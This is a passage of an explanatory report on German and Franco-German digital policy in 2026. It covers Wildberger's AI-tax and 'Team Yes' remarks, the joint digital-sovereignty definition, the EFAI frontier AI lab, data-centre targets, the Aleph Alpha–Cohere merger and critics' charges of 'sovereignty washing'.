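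Cornelißen thinks the question is right but disagrees with the tax, because most software will soon contain an AI model and tax offices would keep arguing over what counts as AI revenue. European suppliers such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which Wildberger praised in the same interview, would also have to pay. Social contributions in Germany come to about 42 percent of gross wages, split roughly equally between employer and employee, so a company that replaces an employee with software saves its share on top of the wage. Cornelißen would instead base companies' social contributions on all the value they create, meaning wages plus profits. A law firm that cut its staff from 60 to 20 would then still contribute through its profits.

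In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026), experts said that an AI tax would miss the cause of the welfare system's problems, threaten medium-sized firms and hurt competitiveness. The economist Marcel Fratzscher called for more state control of AI and warned of a "threat to our existence", according to ntv's *Wildberger fordert Steuer auf KI-Umsätze* (2026). The SPD, the CDU's coalition partner, had already proposed in September that other sources of income and value creation should gradually help finance the welfare state, but it did not choose an instrument either.

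*Wildberger bremst Debatte um KI-Abgabe* (2026) reports that in late November Wildberger described an AI tax as a long-term option and said companies first had to put AI to use. In the December interview he also called the debate about an unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, premature. He said Germany must first use AI to generate growth, and then use the growth to help people through the transition. That leaves open what happens to people who lose their jobs before the growth arrives. He did recognise that young people starting work are already at risk, because some industries are hiring fewer newcomers as machines do certain tasks better. He called young people's entry into work a "task for a generation" that needs new ideas.

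Wildberger told dpa that if Germany used AI far more widely, economic growth beyond the forecast "four or five percent" was "totally realistic" and many jobs could follow. He did not say whose forecast he meant or for which years. Germany's economy last grew by more than 4 percent in 2010, when it was recovering from the financial crisis. Leisegang cites the Ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, which by contrast considers Germany poorly placed for an AI boom. Wildberger himself said that Germany was too slow in using AI, so his figure is better understood as what he thinks Germany could achieve than as a prediction.

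### The dispute over "Team Yes"

The government's digital summit in early November 2026 was almost entirely about AI. In his speech, Merz called AI a matter of social policy and put people at its centre, but Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) objected that the summit had hardly any critical or civil-society voices. Wildberger said that Germany would manage a "comeback" only by embracing AI. On the second day he divided people into a "Team No" and a "Team Yes", placed himself in "Team Yes", and invited everyone to join it.

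Menhard (2026), in *Ein Digitalminister auf Mission*, understood "Team No" in Wildberger's speech to mean anyone who points to AI's risks or doubts its makers' promises. This is a critic's summary, but the division is hard to reconcile with Wildberger's assurance in March that he took people's worries very seriously. Menhard also writes that Wildberger wants large-scale deregulation and a clear strategy for securing computing power.

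Kai Dittmann of the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), which goes to court over fundamental rights, said the summit left too little room for basic questions, such as whether people can reach a public office online, whether it protects their privacy, and whether they find reliable information. He also objected to company bosses dominating a state-funded stage. Jutta Horstmann of the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, thought it right for politicians to take the lead on AI, but complained that the summit offered no positive vision of what society should use AI for and no discussion of where it should not use it. She said that insisting on more AI without that discussion only creates justified scepticism and fear.

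Menhard also objects that AI speeds up existing procedures along with their mistakes. An office that automates a badly designed application process may just reject people faster. She suggests, less convincingly, that Wildberger's personal ties to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explain the gaps in the programme. She cites research by the campaign group LobbyControl for the ties, but gives no evidence that they influenced the summit.

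Menhard's article contains no reply from Wildberger. Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026), published the same week, reports that he wants both speed and trust and intends to bring people along, but that does not answer the complaint about who was missing from the summit. The official motto called for "safe, sovereign and competitive" AI. According to Menhard, no one in the government, including Wildberger, explained whether "sovereign" meant models developed in Europe or open-source models from anywhere.

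## What has the digital sovereignty agenda with France produced?

By December 2026 Germany and France had agreed on a definition of digital sovereignty, coordinated their positions for EU negotiations and launched an AI research lab that should start work in 2027. They had made less progress on products that offices and companies could use instead of American ones. The largest sum from their Berlin summit in November 2025 was €12 billion promised by companies. Wildberger's programme at home consists of shared IT for public bodies, a sovereign cloud and more data centres.

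### What Berlin and Paris mean by sovereignty

Wildberger wants Europe to control its own data and build key technologies itself while continuing to work with American suppliers. In early November 2026 he called for more digital sovereignty but warned against cutting Europe off from international partners (FinanzNachrichten, *Wildberger*, 2026). According to *Souveränitäswashing erreicht die Bundesregierung* (Beckedahl, 2026), he also said on television that some US providers were now building sovereign solutions that would not leak data.

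French President Emmanuel Macron puts more weight on who owns the supplier. In August 2025 he said that sovereignty also meant having "the players and the industrial solutions", and that Europe was dependent in cloud technology (Agence Europe's *Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz reject any foreign interference*). At the Berlin summit he said that Europeans should choose a European solution wherever one exists, and called this a question of loyalty. Merz wanted sovereignty "where achievable" and did not want to exclude any supplier that follows the rules (heise's *Sovereignty Summit*).

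The difference matters most when the state buys something. If a European cloud service is good enough but an American one is better, Macron's rule favours the European service, while Merz's leaves the choice open. In practice the governments are closer. Merz did not reject "Buy European" clauses in public procurement, and the two countries had already promised in the Bundesregierung's *Deutsch-französische Wirtschaftsagenda* (2025) to work towards European preference rules in strategic areas. The two governments had no common position on taxing digital companies, partly because Germany's had not decided what its planned platform levy should cover.

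The German government has also used the term loosely. According to the Federal Chancellery's *Starting signal for a more independent Europe*, digital sovereignty means removing bureaucratic hurdles and creating practical rules that promote innovation. That describes a growth policy, and a country could remove every such hurdle and still be unable to replace its cloud provider.

### The agenda of August 2025 and the Berlin summit

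The joint economic agenda that the two governments adopted in Toulon on 29 August 2025 contains 27 flagship projects, four of them under the heading of digital sovereignty. The first was the Berlin summit. The second was cooperation on cloud services, including a report on how many companies might want a European provider alongside their existing ones. The third was a plan to spread two office software suites, Germany's openDesk and France's La Suite numérique, through their administrations. The fourth was a joint position on EU digital law, which led to their push to delay parts of the AI Act.

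Relations with Washington gave the plans some urgency. The United States had imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court before the summit (Bergt 2026, *Ergebnisse des letzten Digitalgipfels*).

More than 900 people attended the summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, and nearly all EU member states sent delegations, according to the two governments' own note in the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Merz said the state should become an "anchor customer", a large and reliable buyer that helps European suppliers grow. He also promised sovereign digital workplaces for the federal administration within three years (by late 2028), but left open whether they would replace Microsoft Office. Parts of the Chancellery were already using openDesk, an open-source office suite.

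The €12 billion consists of company pledges to invest in Europe's digital economy, not public money. The Chancellery's account does not separate new projects from any the companies had already planned. Days earlier, the German government had celebrated a plan by Google, an American company, to invest €5.5 billion in German data centres, equal to nearly half the pledged total.

Companies also used the summit to announce partnerships. The German software group SAP and the French cloud service Bleu promised to help each other in a crisis, such as a cyberattack that paralyses the cloud (Kerkmann and Bomke, 2025, *Europe's technology leaders organise against "Big Tech"*). SAP and the French AI company Mistral said they would build "Europe's first fully sovereign AI stack". Both governments pledged to prefer it to American products, according to Blankertz (2025), in *At the Sovereignty Summit,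 Europe Put Start-Ups on Stage*. By June 2026 the French digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had cited the first uses of the SAP–Mistral partnership.

### A definition that leaves the American question open

The summit also created a Franco-German task force to define what counts as a European digital service, develop indicators of sovereignty and prepare policy tools for fields such as cloud and AI (Digital Watch's *Europe ramps up bid for digital independence*). Officials from the BMDS, the Chancellery and the French economy ministry's enterprise directorate finished a joint paper in seven months. The paper appeared on 17 June 2026 with BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026).

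The paper defines digital sovereignty as the capability to develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies independently and securely. It breaks this down into six dimensions:

- enforcing one's own legal and political conditions on suppliers
- having the skills to design and use the technology
- creating economic value in the EU
- protecting sensitive data
- being able to change supplier at reasonable cost
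- running resilient infrastructure

The most concrete criterion is that a provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in an EU member state or, "under certain risk-based conditions", in a trusted partner state. A German subsidiary of Amazon or Microsoft has an American parent, so it could meet this criterion only if the United States counts as a trusted partner. The paper describes trusted partners as countries that respect human rights, democracy, the rule of law and basic data protection standards, but does not name any.

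Under the paper's weighting rule, strengths in one dimension can make up for deficits in another, depending on the context, which makes the result even harder to predict. A ministry could cite the paper to accept an American cloud because it is easy to replace, or to reject the same cloud because a foreign government might access the data. Some flexibility makes sense, since a museum's website needs less protection than a tax database. But the paper does not specify how much a deficit in ownership weighs, which Merz and Macron had disagreed about.

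The internet industry association eco welcomed the criteria because they do not equate sovereignty with isolation, and argued against blanket rules on country of origin (eco (2026)). The criteria are not yet binding. The paper commits no public money, sets no conditions for private purchases and does not cover defence or national security. Wildberger wants to write the definition into EU law, and in July 2026 the two governments said they would negotiate together on the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package (Franco-German Ministerial Council (2026)). The definition will have practical effect only if those negotiations succeed.

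The United States suspended access to Anthropic's latest models the week before the paper appeared (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). The episode showed that a foreign government can cut off a service as well as read the data in it.

### The frontier AI lab

France, Germany and the European Commission promised a public-private research initiative to develop frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones. It was to launch in the first quarter of 2026 and be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

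The European Future AI Lab (EFAI) started late. In July 2026 the Franco-German Ministerial Council still listed setting up the initiative's legal entities as a next step, and expected a third member state to join before the end of the summer. The French presidency announced the launch on 2 December 2026 (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The lab has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Because it is a public-private venture, governments may not pay all of that.

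Whether €1 billion is enough depends on what the lab tries to do. CFG estimated that the cost of developing frontier models was growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and expected that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could afford to train them. At that rate, the cost more than doubled during the eight months of delay. The lab probably could not keep up for long if it competed on scale. CFG saw a better opportunity in research that commercial labs have less reason to do, and wanted the mission to centre on models that people can understand and control.

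Germany is also funding frontier AI on its own. The innovation agency SPRIND has a €125 million competition to build three European frontier labs, and planned to support ten teams with computing power for 24 months from July 2026 (SPRIND). The money does not come from Wildberger's ministry.

Smaller projects moved faster. On 18 June 2026, the German AI research centre DFKI and its French counterpart Inria signed an agreement for a joint centre, and they planned to open offices from July (DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty*). The two countries' AI safety institutes agreed to cooperate (Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*). Wildberger and Le Hénanff relaunched a forum for companies, researchers and officials (BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future*), which is to draw up a catalogue of sovereign digital products.

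| Joint project | Promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Summit on digital sovereignty | August 2025 | Took place in November 2025 |
| Joint line on EU digital law | August 2025 | Joint paper in November 2025; the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules in July 2026 |
| Shared use of openDesk and La Suite | August 2025 | openDesk in parts of the Chancellery by November 2025; new federal workplaces due by late 2028 |
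| Definition of sovereignty | November 2025 | Non-binding paper in June 2026 |
| Frontier AI initiative | November 2025 | Launch in December 2026; work due to start in spring 2027 |
| Catalogue of sovereign products | June 2026 | Task of the new forum |

### The Deutschland-Stack and the sovereign cloud

In his speech of 7 May 2026, Wildberger described the Deutschland-Stack as a common digital foundation for the state, made up of standards, cloud infrastructure and a platform for applications. The digital identity wallet and a planned "Deutschland-App" are to run on it. A city that wants to issue parking permits online could then use the shared login and cloud instead of buying its own. The sovereign cloud is meant to provide a secure basis for the state's work.

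Common standards help with sovereignty because they make suppliers easier to replace. If every authority's software uses the same open interfaces, the state can change a cloud provider without rebuilding each application. But a shared platform also concentrates risk, because if one of its layers depends on a single foreign company, so does every authority that uses the platform. Choosing suppliers for the stack therefore matters more than choosing them for any single office.

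Wildberger presented the stack and the cloud as work in progress and did not say how many authorities used either. How far the stack spreads will depend largely on the Länder.

### Twice the data centres, four times the AI capacity

The government's data-centre strategy aims to double Germany's capacity by 2030 and quadruple the part used for AI. If Germany meets both targets, AI's share of the total will double. From 2026, this would require total capacity to grow by about 19 percent a year and AI capacity by about 41 percent. Wildberger gave neither a starting figure nor an interim result in his speech, so readers cannot judge from it whether Germany is on course.

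He also set no condition on ownership, so a new Google data centre near Frankfurt would count towards the target just as a European one would. That is reasonable if the aim is enough computing power in the country, but it does little to give Germany control over it. The Franco-German paper, by contrast, calls for enough *sovereign* data centres, which would be under domestic control and, in future, rely mainly on European technology.

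Electricity is another constraint. The paper lists competitive energy prices among the conditions for building more computing infrastructure. In July 2026 the two governments promised to cooperate on connecting data centres to the energy system and using their waste heat, and to share experience with permits. Blankertz had criticised the reception of Google's plan for ignoring the plan's environmental impact, and expected much of the money to be spent on chips from the American company Nvidia. According to Menhard, Wildberger was still calling for a strategy on computing power at the November 2026 digital summit.

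### Is Aleph Alpha still a sovereign choice?

Wildberger's best-known success story is the merger of Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, with Cohere, Canada's leading one. In May 2026 he told the Bundestag that the two were becoming a "German-Canadian AI champion" worth around $20 billion, and that the Schwarz Group, the German retail group behind Lidl, would be the "sovereign infrastructure partner". He called the merger industrial policy that delivers.

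The $20 billion is an estimate of what the company is worth, not money that anyone will spend in Germany. Wildberger presented the merger as proof that government support for European AI works well, but did not say which measure led to it.

Control of the company matters more for sovereignty than its price. Wildberger did not tell parliament where the top holding company would have its seat, or how the owners would divide the shares and votes. Providing computing power does not by itself give an infrastructure partner a say over the company's models or strategy.

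Under his own ministry's definition, published six weeks later, the merged company meets the ownership criterion outright if its top holding company is in Germany. If the holding company is in Canada, the merged company can meet the criterion only as a provider from a trusted partner state, under conditions that depend on the risk. Canada should qualify as such a partner more easily than most countries, and keeping data in the Schwarz Group's German data centres would count in the company's favour. A German authority could then reasonably treat the merged company as a sovereign supplier for many uses. But it would be wrong to call it a "European champion", and decisions about Aleph Alpha's technology could move to Canada. For the most sensitive uses, an authority would also need to know whether American investors or business in the United States expose the company to US law.

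### "Sovereignty washing"

The digital rights activist Beckedahl accuses the minister of falling for "sovereignty washing". He argues that Amazon's and Microsoft's sovereign clouds have German subsidiaries, staff and data centres but still belong to the same US parent companies. The US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data from US companies and their subsidiaries. A representative of Microsoft France could not guarantee under oath that no data would go to US authorities.

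That testimony contradicts an unqualified assurance that no European data will go to Washington this way, though it does not prove that any has. Technical safeguards, such as giving only the customer the encryption keys, can reduce the risk, but they do not help if the parent company stops delivering updates or a government orders it to end the service.

Beckedahl also objects to the idea that closer ties to the United States make Germany safer. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mit mehr Abhängigkeit digital souverän werden?* (2026), he criticises the government for courting Nvidia and Amazon at an investors' summit, and for plans to have the three federal intelligence services handle secrets with Google Cloud software. The second criticism is serious, but Wildberger has little power to act on it because Merz's order exempts the security services' IT from the BMDS's approval.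 The joint definition does not cover national security either, so the sovereignty rules are weakest for some of the state's most sensitive data.

Blankertz, an economist at the anti-monopoly organisation Rebalance Now, doubts that buying from European start-ups is enough. Google alone has bought or invested in more than 6,000 companies, so buying from a European start-up may still benefit an American group. But a minority stake does not necessarily bring control, and the joint definition calls for providers to disclose who owns them. Blankertz also found that open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, played a small part at the Berlin summit. Neither Merz nor Macron mentioned it in his closing speech, though she thought a European text editor shown there might be more useful to most citizens than a frontier AI model.

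The ministry responds that sovereignty does not mean isolation, and that European governments and companies need access to the best technology available. The joint paper also gives open source an important role in making systems replaceable. Both points are sound, and replacing American software everywhere at once would be expensive and would leave many offices with worse tools. But staying open to American suppliers preserves a choice only if there are alternatives, and European suppliers need orders to develop them.

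The promise to act as an anchor customer is therefore a fair test of the programme, because keeping it depends mostly on the government itself. Jan Oetjen, who heads the Berlin hardware maker Fritz, urged the two governments at the 2025 summit to act uncompromisingly and, if necessary, alone (heise's *European Digital Summit*). A year later Bergt called the results "a bit of digital sovereignty". In the Chancellery's account, Merz attached no quota or budget to the anchor-customer promise. Wildberger's veto over IT spending does not let him make other ministries buy European products.
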